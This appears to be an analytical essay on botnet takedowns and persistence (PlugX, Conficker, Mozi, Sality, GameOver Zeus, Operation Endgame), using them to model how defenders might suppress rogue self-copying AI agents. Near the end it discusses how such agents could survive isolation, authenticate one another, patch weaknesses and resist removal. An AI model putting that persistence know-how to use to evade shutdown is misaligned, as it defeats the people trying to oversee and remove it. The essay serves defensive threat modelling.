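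The cleanup of PlugX came close to this. PlugX is a spying program that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used for years. A version from 2020 copies itself onto USB sticks and from there to other computers. It spread far beyond its targets, and its operators seem to have abandoned it because they could not manage so many machines, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. The program kept connecting to a server at one fixed internet address. Sekoia's *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the French security company took over that address for $7 in September 2023.

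PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Aimé and Meslay found that the same reply from the server would trigger it on every infected computer. French police worked with the FBI, which obtained the first of nine American warrants in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Sekoia also built a portal where other governments could choose which networks to clean. Operations in ten countries then sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

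The deletion command worked on every copy, but the deletions still took months because a computer could receive the command only when it was switched on and connected to the server. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant*, from December 2024, reports "a consistent rate of disinfection" since the first warrant and says that numerous computers were still infected. The steady rate suggests that many computers connected only rarely, that USB sticks were causing new infections, or both. If the same computers had connected every day, the deletions under the first warrant would have cleaned most of them and the rate would have dropped.

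The worm could survive on USB sticks because the delete command cleaned a computer but not the stick that had infected it. Plugging the stick in again could restart the infection. Aimé and Meslay wrote a second program that cleaned any stick plugged into the computer, but the campaign mostly avoided it because it rearranged people's files. The program also could not reach unplugged sticks or computers that never went online. Aimé and Meslay concluded that spreading by USB stick makes the worm "nearly unstoppable".

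A model company that banned API-dependent agents could cut off every copy it recognised within a day, without waiting for each one to call in. Later generations would descend from the copies that had already moved elsewhere.

### What a sinkhole counts

PlugX also shows how hard it is to count infections. In six months Sekoia's sinkhole recorded more than 2.5 million IP addresses, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. PlugX doesn't assign infected machines an identifying number, so Sekoia could count only addresses.

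Counting IP addresses is a poor way to count infected machines because internet providers reassign addresses, so one computer can appear many times. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months. A weekly count of addresses would have made Germany look much more infected than it was. Address counts can also be too low when many machines share an address, as in an office or on a network where the provider puts many customers behind one. The study excluded India because this practice was so common there. Shadowserver gave a similar warning about its own sinkhole figures in Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP addresses*.

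SecurityWeek reports that PlugX was still spreading at 20,000 infections a day. If about 100,000 computers were active and 20,000 new ones joined each day, the total could hold steady only if infections lasted five days on average. That seems much too short for a program whose victims typically don't know it is there, so many of the "new infections" were probably old ones with new addresses.

Asghari and colleagues reduced the problem by using the average number of addresses seen per hour, since few machines change address within an hour. This average misses computers that are switched off, so it underestimates the total, but it is good enough to measure how fast the total rises or falls if the share of machines online stays about the same. They also discarded the weeks that deviated most from the surrounding trend, because the sinkhole had sometimes been offline for hours or even weeks,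 and an outage could look like a successful cleanup.

Sinkholes also count infections that do nothing except call a server the botnet's operators no longer control. A call shows that the software is running, but not whether it is still spreading. To find that out, researchers must watch for attempts to infect other machines.

Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen did this in *MoZombie* for Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. Of the members they found by asking known bots for their contact lists, 172,706 had never tried to infect the researchers' decoy addresses. All but 6,065 of those had sent traffic to a larger set of unused addresses, so most of the apparently quiet machines were still searching for victims and had been missed because there were too few decoys.

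### Decay in populations that still copy themselves

The longest record of decay comes from Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. An industry group, the Conficker Working Group, took control of the domain names the worm used, and by early 2009 its operators had lost most of the network. Asghari and colleagues analysed the sinkhole's logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

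Losing its operators did not stop Conficker from growing. In most countries the number of infected machines kept rising until around the end of 2010, although Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared. It levelled off when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and then fell along a curve that Asghari and colleagues describe as

bots(t) = He^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the peak, t_P its date and γ the decay rate. In the median country γ was 0.009 a week, which means that the botnet shrank by 37% a year. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest over 50%. At the median rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

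Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker when Asghari and colleagues wrote. At about the same time, the security company DomainTools reported in *Farsight TXT Record* that more than 700,000 infected addresses were routinely calling in. In February 2026 a network operator wrote on the mailing list NANOG (2026) that Conficker and even older worms were still scanning for victims. The operator gave no count, so the post supports only the claim that some copies survive.

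The 37% is Conficker's net rate of decline. In the model, this is γ = d − b(1 − I/N), the amount by which removal exceeded new infection. Conficker was still spreading, and some companies struggled with repeated reinfection, so owners must have been cleaning or discarding machines faster than 37% a year. The same effort against a faster-spreading worm might have produced no decline.

Asghari and colleagues tried to fit epidemic models to the data but decided against them. The models assume constant rates, which is unrealistic over six years, and a common version assumes that machines cannot be reinfected. For some countries, different combinations of rates also fitted the data equally well. The data therefore show the net decline reliably, but not the separate rates of copying and removal.

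Çetin and colleagues came closer to measuring removal itself, because they followed individual customers and knew when each had changed address, though their figures still include some reinfection. The PlugX deletions give a total but no removal rate, because nobody knows how many computers were infected at the start or how many were reinfected.

The Conficker data also show signs of safe places. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of the Windows versions it could infect, so the owners of infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade. Some of these machines also had other infections. Over six weeks in 2014, 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole of another botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's. A day-by-day comparison, which is less affected by changing addresses, gave 6%.

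Countries with national centres for cleaning up botnets did no better than the rest. Their peaks and decay rates were scattered among those of other countries, and the difference in decay was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). At least two of the centres had sent Conficker reports to internet providers, who may have ignored them because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. The number of poorly protected machines did matter. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, other things being equal, probably in part because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. In the model, the countries with more unlicensed software have a higher capacity.

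Mozi has not declined in the same way. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent its bots an update that removed the malicious software. Mohammed and colleagues monitored the botnet for ten months in 2025 and still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, with no clear downward trend. Earlier researchers had counted 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and around 17,000 in 2022. The studies did not use identical methods, but the update does not seem to have had a large, lasting effect.

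Nobody appears to be maintaining Mozi. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022, and Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions during the study. Individual copies had a median lifetime of about 10 hours and a mean of about 49, although a few lasted throughout the study. If these figures are right, Mozi needs about 6,100 new infections a day to keep its numbers steady.

The true number of new infections needed each day may be lower. Mohammed and colleagues measured lifetimes by the identifier each bot receives on infection, so a device that restarts and catches Mozi again counts as a new bot. They also gave a lifetime of zero to any bot they saw only once. In a related measurement, they found that the machines that distribute the malware had a mean lifetime of 8.7 days when single sightings were left out. If bots lasted that long, about 1,400 new infections a day would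 be enough.

On either estimate, Mozi has persisted because it replaces its losses, with no operator and without learning anything new. This works only while there are enough vulnerable machines. Conficker's supply shrank as people replaced old versions of Windows, but Mozi's appears to be renewed. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old or unsupported devices had recently gone online. Rogue AI agents could persist in the same way if suitable machines kept appearing, even if defenders removed most copies within days.

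## Botnets without a command server

Police usually try to seize a botnet's command server, so some operators have built peer-to-peer botnets, which don't have one. Nugache, one of the first, appeared in early 2006. By November 2012 eleven were active. *SoK*, a 2013 paper by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, estimated the size of all eleven and tested how easily defenders could disable them. Defenders have since acted against every family in the study, most recently Sality, so we can compare the paper's ratings with what happened.

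### How the bots stay in touch

Each bot in a peer-to-peer network keeps a peer list of the addresses of some other infected machines. At regular intervals it contacts them, removes those that no longer answer, and requests new addresses and commands from the rest. An operator therefore needs to send a command to only a few bots, and it spreads from bot to bot. If police disconnect some machines, the remaining bots replace those addresses during their regular checks.

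Most bots can open connections to other machines but can't accept them, because a home router or office firewall blocks incoming connections. The minority that can be reached from outside relay traffic for the rest.

Any machine can join such a network, so the bots need a way to tell the operator's commands from a stranger's. The operator usually adds a digital signature to each command, using a private key that the bots never receive. Every bot carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Storm, a botnet that appeared in 2007, didn't sign its commands, and researchers demonstrated in 2008 that anyone could make its bots run any program. All the botnets active in November 2012 signed their commands.

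Signatures protect a botnet's commands but not its peer lists. Checking that a new peer is really a bot would require a central authority, which these botnets are designed to avoid. Defenders can therefore join the network with their own computers, and most takedowns of these botnets have relied on doing so.

Many botnets also have a backup channel for bots that lose contact with the others. In GameOver Zeus, a network built to steal bank passwords, a bot that had gone seven days without an update first tried a few fixed addresses. It then looked up domain names from a list of 1,000 that changed every week. Every bot calculated the same list, so the operator could recover lost bots by registering a few of the names.

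### How defenders take over the network

Defenders first need a map of the network. They can crawl it by asking known bots for their peer lists, then asking the machines on those lists for theirs. They can also run sensors, which are their own computers that get onto the peer lists and record which bots contact them. Rossow and colleagues did both, after giving their sensors three weeks to become well known in each network. For Sality, the crawlers found fewer than 3% of the addresses that the sensors did, because Sality's bots shared only the addresses of publicly reachable machines.

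Even a good map of a botnet soon goes out of date. About 140,000 GameOver Zeus bots contacted the sensors in a day, and the network gained up to 25,000 new infections a day.

Defenders next insert false peers, which are sinkholes that follow the botnet's rules closely enough for bots to keep them on their lists and pass them on to other bots. Defenders then remove the genuine addresses until each bot knows only sinkholes. They could also cut the links without adding sinkholes, but Rossow and colleagues consider this a last resort. It leaves defenders with no log of infected machines to clean and almost no way to try again if it fails.

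Defenders must also stop the isolated bots from reconnecting through the backup channel. Sometimes the sinkholes are enough to do this. In the spam botnet Kelihos, a bot turned to its backup channel only when none of its peers answered, so a sinkhole that kept answering prevented the switch.

### Which designs resisted best

Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of these attacks and tried them on live botnets. The table gives their main results for the four families. Each count is the number of internet addresses seen in 24 hours, with separate networks of the same version added together.

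| Botnet | Found by crawling | Found by sensors | Resistance to isolation | Backup channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, versions 3 and 4 | 24,464 | 1,007,899 | High: bots kept peers with a good record | None |
| GameOver Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | Moderate: bots blocked addresses that contacted them too often | 1,000 domain names a week |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 1,154,329 | 1,403,749 | Low: bots accepted peer lists they had not asked for | None |
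| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | Not measured | Low: one message could replace a whole peer list | A domain name leading to other infected machines |

Sality's strength was a reputation system in which each bot scored its peers by whether they answered correctly, and a new peer could displace only those with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by following the rules, but they could not displace the genuine peers, which also had high scores. The researchers found a flaw that let them invalidate the genuine peers' entries on publicly reachable bots, but found no equivalent for the majority behind firewalls. They called the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

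They rated GameOver Zeus as difficult for a different reason. Defenders could redirect its bots, but only temporarily unless several domain registries cooperated to block its backup domain names.

A botnet's resistance to attack did not explain how long it had lasted. ZeroAccess, which dated from 2009, was one of the oldest families, even though the prototype attack could completely overwrite its bots' peer lists.

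### The takedowns that followed

ZeroAccess's operators could repair their botnet. In June 2013, soon after researchers publicly described the flaw, the operators began sending their bots a new version that fixed it. The security company Symantec started its takeover in July, before the update had reached every machine, and cut off more than half a million bots, but the operators kept the rest. The botnet's advertising fraud still ran on central servers, although the bots' communications did not, and in December Microsoft and European police moved against those servers.

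Investigators took down the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that it infected 500,000 to 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. On 7 May, Ukrainian police seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The criminals used these servers, but the bots could have found replacements through their peers. On 30 May, investigators took over the peer-to-peer network itself, after a court in Pittsburgh authorised them to redirect the bots to substitute servers. Police from more than ten countries took part.

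They dealt with the backup channel at the same time. The weekly domain names used six endings, including .com and .ru. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014) lists the names under every ending except .ru as seized and pointed at its sinkhole.

The number of infected machines then fell from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*, a news report on the Justice Department's figures. This 31% drop in a month was far faster than Conficker's decline of 37% a year. The fall was larger in Britain, where the National Crime Agency (2014) reported that two-thirds fewer addresses were reaching the sinkhole. Many people in Britain had installed antivirus tools after the publicity, so at least some of the fall came from people removing the malware.

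Six weeks after the takeover, *Crooks Seek Revival of 'Gameover Zeus' Botnet* (Krebs, 2014) reported that criminals were trying to revive the botnet. *Gameover ZeuS Re-Emerges As Fast-Fluxing Botnet* (tylke) says they had removed the peer-to-peer code from the new version and hid their servers behind a changing set of hacked machines. They may have decided that decentralisation was no longer worth the trouble, or may just have wanted something quick to build.

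Kelihos was easier to take down but kept coming back. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. By November 2012 a third was running with much the same design, and Rossow and colleagues expected the same attack to work again. The final takedown came in April 2017, when police also arrested Pyotr Levashov. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* names Levashov as the main person behind Kelihos and two earlier peer-to-peer botnets, Storm and Waledac. One operator had therefore operated for ten years through a succession of botnets, none of which was especially hard to disable.

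Hajime and Mozi are harder to disrupt because their bots find one another through the public network behind BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with millions of lawful users. Defenders can't shut that network down just to stop a botnet. Hajime appeared in 2016 and spread among household devices, as Mirai did. Its author remains unknown. Researchers found no attack code in it, and it even blocked some of the network ports that Mirai used, which may be why no large operation against it followed.

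The update that shut down most of Mozi in 2023 carried a valid signature, so whoever sent it had the operators' private key. With that key, a defender can use the botnet's own distribution system to remove it, without isolating any bots. A flaw in the command system can serve the same purpose as the key. TechRadar's *FBI takes down Russian malware network used to attack NATO allies* describes a tool the FBI built in 2023 that made Snake, a Russian spying program, overwrite its own vital components. But removing the software does not prevent reinfection, which is how Mozi survived.

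Glupteba had ordinary command servers and a backup channel that nobody could seize. If the servers disappeared, the bots searched the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of payments copied across thousands of computers, for transactions in which the operators had hidden the address of a new server. In December 2021, when Glupteba had infected about a million Windows computers, Google disrupted it and sued two of the alleged operators. A new campaign was under way by the middle of 2022. Defenders could still attack each new server, because the blockchain held only its address, but they had to do so again whenever the operators replaced it.

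Having many channels does not always protect a botnet. In 2026 Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four channels designed to resist a takedown. CrowdStrike still disrupted the botnet in a coordinated operation, which it describes in *Disrupting Glassworm*.

### The end of Sality

Sality began in 2003 as a virus with central servers, and its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008. When the takedown happened on 31 August 2026, two networks, versions 3 and 4, were still running. They had the same operator and much of the same code, but bots in one network could not communicate with bots in the other.

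The operator could still put the botnet to new uses at short notice. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the bots flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv. In September 2023 they attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange with a program the operator had finished seconds before sending it out. CrowdStrike suspects that a personal grudge motivated the attack on the exchange.

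Muncaster (2026) reports in *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* that Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and that the partners held weekly operational calls in the final weeks of the operation. The U.S. Department of Justice led the American side with the FBI and the Pentagon's criminal investigators, who wanted to protect the military's network.

CrowdStrike exploited the reputation system that had made Sality resilient. Every 40 minutes, a bot checked whether the peers on its list were still online. Peers that answered gained reputation, and those that repeatedly failed to answer lost it until the bot deleted them. CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that bots deleted their genuine peers, and it replaced those peers with sinkholes. The bots could not tell a sinkhole from an infected machine because they accepted any peer that was reachable and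 answered correctly.

CrowdStrike began with the publicly reachable machines, because commands travelled through them. Most machines were behind firewalls and the company could not reach them, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their own checks and then emptied their lists. Rossow and colleagues had found no method for this step in 2012. One of those colleagues, Tillmann Werner, worked on the 2026 operation as a CrowdStrike researcher and called it the company's most complex botnet takeover (The Next Web, 2026).

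Sality had no backup channel, but bots might still have held instructions to download files from particular websites. A downloaded program could have reconnected them to the operator, a danger the 2013 study had pointed out. Police and CrowdStrike therefore had those download addresses taken offline as well.

Figures from 2012 support CrowdStrike's view that the operator could not have replaced the flawed software. Version 4 had fixed a serious vulnerability in how bots downloaded files, but the sensors detected only 95,809 addresses running it in a day, compared with 912,090 running version 3.

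The takedown did not clean any of the more than 15,000 infected machines. Until their owners clean them, the program that diverts cryptocurrency payments can presumably keep running, since it works without new commands.

Press accounts differ on whether the operator could recover the botnet. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) describes it as irrecoverable, while *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) says it is unclear whether the operator will rebuild. Police announced no arrests. The operator has probably lost the machines behind firewalls, because they now contact only sinkholes. The operator may be able to regain the publicly reachable machines, because a network that admits anyone who answers correctly would also admit the operator.

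### Did decentralisation protect Sality?

Sality lasted 23 years, but it used central servers for the first five, so decentralisation can account for at most 18 of those years. Other decentralised botnets lasted much less time. The first version of Kelihos survived for under a year, and GameOver Zeus for less than three.

Decentralisation also did little to keep Sality large. The sensors recorded about a million addresses in a day in 2012, and about 15,000 machines remained in 2026. Addresses overstate the number of machines, but even if there were only half a million machines in 2012, the botnet lost 97% of them before the takedown. It shrank by more than 20% a year, close to Conficker's rate in the countries where Conficker declined most slowly, and Conficker's operators had lost control of most of their network by early 2009. Decentralisation preserved the operator's control over Sality's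 remaining machines, but it did not stop people from replacing old computers.

The other reading is that Sality fell as soon as somebody made the effort. Its weaknesses had existed for years, and part of the method for exploiting them was known by 2012. None of the accounts from 2026 mentions an earlier full attempt that failed. But the operation was evidently difficult, and Europol became involved nine years before the operation succeeded. The delay may also have helped the defenders, because in 2012 they would have had to isolate perhaps thirty to seventy times as many machines while new infections kept arriving.

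The second reading fits the record better, provided "effort" means years of skilled work. Peer-to-peer design made a takedown take more work, and for a long time nobody was willing to do it. The evidence that the design protects a botnet would be stronger if well-funded teams had attacked one repeatedly and failed. In the known cases, some takedowns were temporary or partial, but no network withstood everything defenders tried.

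### What carries over to AI agents

All these takedowns exploited the bots' dependence on their operator. A bot that can't receive commands is of little use to the person who built it, so isolating the bots defeats the botnet even while the software stays on the machines. A rogue AI agent makes its own decisions, so if defenders cut 15,000 agents off from one another, each could still work and copy itself. The agents would lose whatever they had gained from cooperating, such as shared money or warnings about defenders, but nobody knows how much that would matter.

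Being cut off from each other would hurt agents more if they divided up their work. A large model spread over several servers stops working when the links between them fail. Groups that pooled their income to rent hardware would also suffer. The separate cells Wijk describes, each handling its own security, would lose much less.

Agents that do cooperate would have to recognise one another, which may be harder for them than for a botnet. The signature system works because the operator keeps the private key away from the infected machines. Without an operator, the key has to be stored with the agents, and defenders who capture a copy that holds it could sign commands to all the others. Each agent could instead have its own key and vouch for the copies it makes. A captured copy would then expose only one identity, but defenders could use that identity to introduce false agents until the others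 noticed.

The agents might also try to recognise each other by how they reason or write. This would not keep defenders out if the model is open-weight, since they could run it too. Defenders could also study their own copy to learn which approaches deceive it, much as researchers take apart a captured bot.

What defenders learned would work on the whole population only if the agents stay similar enough. Agents that edit their own prompts and tools might repair a flaw as quickly as ZeroAccess's operators did, but such edits may not remove a weakness in their shared weights. If only some copies adopt a new communication protocol, the population splits, as Sality's did.

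Experiments could measure how often copies of one model share a weakness. Researchers could run many copies separately in a closed test network for weeks, letting them edit their own files, then find a method that disables one copy and try it on the rest. They could compare the share it disables with the share that must be removed for the population to shrink. In the earlier example of monthly deletions, where survivors can multiply 4.5-fold between actions, each action must remove more than 78% of the copies. Exploiting a weakness shared by 95% of the copies would be enough to eradicate them if the weakness lasted, while exploiting one shared by half would only slow their growth.

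A second experiment could add impostors to a group of cooperating agents and measure how many of the real agents accept them, and for how long. Researchers could also cut the links between agents and compare how long isolated and connected copies keep running. If isolated copies lasted just as long, the methods that brought down GameOver Zeus and Sality would help little, and defenders would have to remove the agents one machine or account at a time.

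## Why some botnets return after a takedown and others do not

Most botnets still depend on command servers, which police can seize in a day. The botnet may come back anyway, because seizing the servers alone does not remove the software on victims' machines, the people who run the botnet or the income that pays for it. Takedowns differ in how many of these they remove.

### What defenders removed and how soon each network returned

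| Network | Takedown | What defenders removed | Arrests at the time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock | March 2011 | Command servers | None | None known |
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Command servers; software disabled on victims' machines | None | None known |
| DNSChanger | November 2011 | The operators' servers | Six | None known |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Most command servers | None | Within weeks |
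| Emotet | January 2021 | Command servers; software deleted in April | Two | November 2021, after about 10 months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Command servers, software and $8.6 million in cryptocurrency | None | December 2023, after 3 to 4 months |
| Lumma | May 2025 | About 2,300 domain names | None | Within weeks |
| Danabot | May 2025 | Command servers | None, but 16 people charged | November 2025, after about 6 months |
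| StealC | June 2026 | Servers and domain names | None announced | By November 2026 |

The three networks that stayed down were Rustock, which sent spam; Coreflood, which stole banking passwords; and DNSChanger, which redirected more than 300,000 computers to false websites. The FBI replaced Coreflood's servers with new ones that sent infected machines a command to disable the malware, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011). Police stopped DNSChanger by physically seizing its servers. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) reports that most people regard that operation as a success.

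TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot infected computers and gave other criminals access to them, often for ransomware. TrickBot recovered quickly from a takedown led by Microsoft. Within about a week, Microsoft had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had found, but the operators kept adding new ones and could still use the infected computers. Lumma, a password-stealing program, recovered just as quickly from its own takedown.

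Emotet and Qakbot took longer to return. Police had used each botnet's own servers to send out a file that removed the malware, so the operators had to infect new machines. Emotet's operators had help from TrickBot, another botnet, whose surviving machines installed the new version of Emotet. A takedown can therefore fail because defenders left another botnet running.

Danabot doesn't fit this pattern, because it stayed away longer than Qakbot even though the operation against it mainly involved servers and criminal charges. Zscaler's *Operation Endgame 2.0* (2025) dates the announcement to 22 May, and Paganini's *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (2025) describes a new version with its own command servers six months later. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of deleting software from everything else that differed between them. The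 dates of return are also not fully comparable, because Qakbot's marks a small email campaign, whereas Lumma was soon stealing passwords at close to its old rate.

### Did the takedown reach the whole network?

A botnet can recover quickly if defenders missed part of it, which is one reason some return after a takedown. Nadji and colleagues built a system called rza to check for this. It starts with the domain names that a court allowed defenders to seize. It then uses a log of past look-ups at a large North American internet provider to find the addresses those names pointed to in the week before the takedown, and the other names that pointed to the same addresses. This can reveal names that defenders missed, because servers cost more than names and operators tend to run many names on the same few machines.

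Rza removes popular websites from the resulting list, then picks out domain names that known malware has contacted and domain names with a poor reputation score. It also runs captured malware in a laboratory while blocking the malware's servers, to find out whether the malware has another way to connect.

To score a takedown, Nadji and colleagues divided the median number of daily look-ups for a wider set of names by the median for the names that defenders had seized. A ratio of one or less means that defenders missed little. They applied this to three operations by Microsoft:

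- **Kelihos (2011).** The ratio for malware-linked names was 0.9, and look-ups of the seized names stopped on the day of the takedown.
- **Zeus (2012).** The ratio was again close to one, but Microsoft's operation interfered with another defender's sinkhole.
- **3322.org (2012).** Microsoft took over a whole domain service used by the Nitol botnet and redirected the names it considered malicious. Look-ups of malware-linked names were about 14 times as numerous as look-ups of the redirected names. Microsoft had, in effect, given the malicious names it missed a more reliable service than before.

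Nadji and colleagues examined 45 botnets active in April 2013. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by seizing domain names alone. Of those 42, 25 had no backup plan and 17 had only a fixed list of further names or addresses. The other three botnets could generate new names or switch to peer-to-peer communication.

This is encouraging for defenders, but it is a forecast, and it covers only machines that are already infected. The Kelihos takedown scored well, but new variants appeared soon afterwards. *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (Dark Reading, 2013) reports that when defenders sinkholed the next version in 2012, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day. The ratio covers only the two weeks around the takedown, so it can indicate whether defenders reached the whole network but not whether somebody will build another.

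### What happened to 48 attack-for-hire sites

Attack-for-hire sites let customers flood a website or a rival's home connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest sites, about half of those then in business. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks all 48 sites, including the ones that disappeared.

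Of the 48 sites seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used nearly the same domain name with a different ending. In May 2023 police seized 11 sites, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. Operators had become faster at getting a site online after registering a new name. This took the median site eight hours after the December seizures, but for the nine sites seized twice, it took one hour the second time. Operators were also moving out of the police's reach, since the share of seized names registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%.

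The returning sites did not win back most of their customers. After December, visits were 80–90% below their earlier level, and the domain names that appeared after May attracted hardly anyone. Some users may have been afraid of arrest. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake attack sites that warned people who registered, and police visited a few of those people at home. Other users may not have found the new addresses.

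The number of attacks still recovered. Weekly attacks recorded by one network of decoy servers fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 after the December seizures, and those recorded by another fell from 80,000 to 40,000. Both counts returned to normal in about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may account for only part of the fall. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to new, small sites. The two biggest sites, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, had survived both rounds of seizures.

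The operation's success therefore depends on the measure used. About half the sites closed for good and the survivors lost most of their visitors, but within weeks there were as many attacks as before. Police have continued to act against these services, and in April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported the seizure of another 53 domain names. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the research, argues that reducing these services to a niche for committed criminals would be a success. A similar result for rogue AI agents would count as suppression, though the remaining agents would be the ones best at surviving.

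### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, Operation Endgame has repeatedly targeted the programs that give other criminals a way into computers. The table lists its main phases.

| Phase | Main targets | Servers taken down | Action against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Smokeloader, Pikabot, Bumblebee, TrickBot | More than 100 | 4 arrests; 8 fugitives added to a most-wanted list |
| May 2025 | Danabot and successors of earlier targets | About 300 | 20 arrest warrants |
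| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | None announced |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, StealC, CastleRAT | 235 | No arrests or charges |

TrickBot was among the targets of a takedown in 2024, more than three years after Microsoft's operation against it. *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, called the new action a follow-up to the "successful takedown" of Emotet. Emotet had returned within a year of that takedown, although by 2024 it had been quiet again for about a year.

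Police then used a database seized from Smokeloader, which listed the customers who had paid for access to infected machines, and detained and questioned five people. Other actions closed cryptocurrency exchanges that handled criminal money. The May 2025 phase targeted groups that had re-emerged since the year before, according to Operation Endgame's own running account, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. In November 2025 police took down a thousand servers in the same week that researchers reported Danabot's return.

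StealC came back faster. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that investigators traced its rebuilt network to a bulletproof hosting company that the FBI had seized in October 2026. That November, authorities also targeted CastleRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer, and Gootloader, which spread through hacked websites. Police took 120 servers from CastleRAT and 14 from Gootloader, and cleaned 681 websites. Dutch police took investigative action against Gootloader's main suspect.

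### Which of the published figures measure lasting effect

A count of seized servers measures the defenders' work but doesn't show whether the operators replaced what they lost. The figure of 102 StealC servers is hard to interpret because the sources seem to differ on the period it covers. Martin describes more than 100 servers as the result of one week's action. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) gives the figure after saying that Dutch police had watched continuously for new StealC servers since June, which suggests a running total. If so, police removed about five servers a week for five months, and the operators kept renting new ones throughout.

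Such figures are also easy to misread. ZeroFox, a security company, says the 300 servers and 650 domain names removed in May 2025 all belonged to Danabot, but those are the totals for every target in that phase.

Most of the other figures describe harm already done. Police recovered 27 million stolen logins in June 2026 and data on 6.4 million more in November, which helps victims protect themselves but doesn't show that the theft has stopped. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) also describes past harm: at least 25,000 infected computers and $28.8 million in ransomware losses since 2018. Police did take money from the criminals in June by freezing €41 million in cryptocurrency, but how much this weakens them depends on what they have left.

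Cleaning infected websites comes closer to having a lasting effect, because an operator has to break into each one again. In June police cleaned 14,971 websites infected with SocGholish. But they also found leaked passwords for 1.4 million websites, which anyone who had them could use until the owners changed them.

A better measure would be the number of newly infected machines before the takedown and at intervals afterwards. For StealC, only the count from before the takedown exists. Microsoft linked StealC and Amadey to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. The same count for two weeks in September would show how much the June takedown had achieved by then.

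Publicity also affects which takedowns people know about. Police announce an operation on the day it succeeds, but they seldom announce that an investigation collapsed or that a network recovered six months later, so the public record contains too many apparent successes. Security companies create the opposite bias, because they write about a famous botnet when it returns, while nobody announces that Rustock has stayed down for another year. The table of nine networks has both biases because it includes only well-known cases.

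The study by Vu and colleagues largely avoids this because they were already monitoring the sites before the seizures and knew what happened to each one. The sites were small businesses, often run by people with modest skills, so the share that closed is not a good estimate for a botnet like Qakbot. A similar study of botnets would need to list the takedowns in advance and make the same checks on each after six months, a year and two years.

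### Do botnets return because their operators stay free?

A common explanation is that botnets return because the people who built them are still free, still have the code and can recruit again. There is good evidence for the first part. According to Nadji and colleagues, the takedown of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, relied on seizing its domain names, and the operators bribed a domain registrar to give them back. A bot could not have bribed the registrar. The same people have also run several botnets in succession. Operation Endgame links SocGholish to the Russian group Evil Corp, which was earlier responsible for the Zeus and Dridex malware. Kelihos followed two earlier botnets by the same operator and ended for good only with an arrest.

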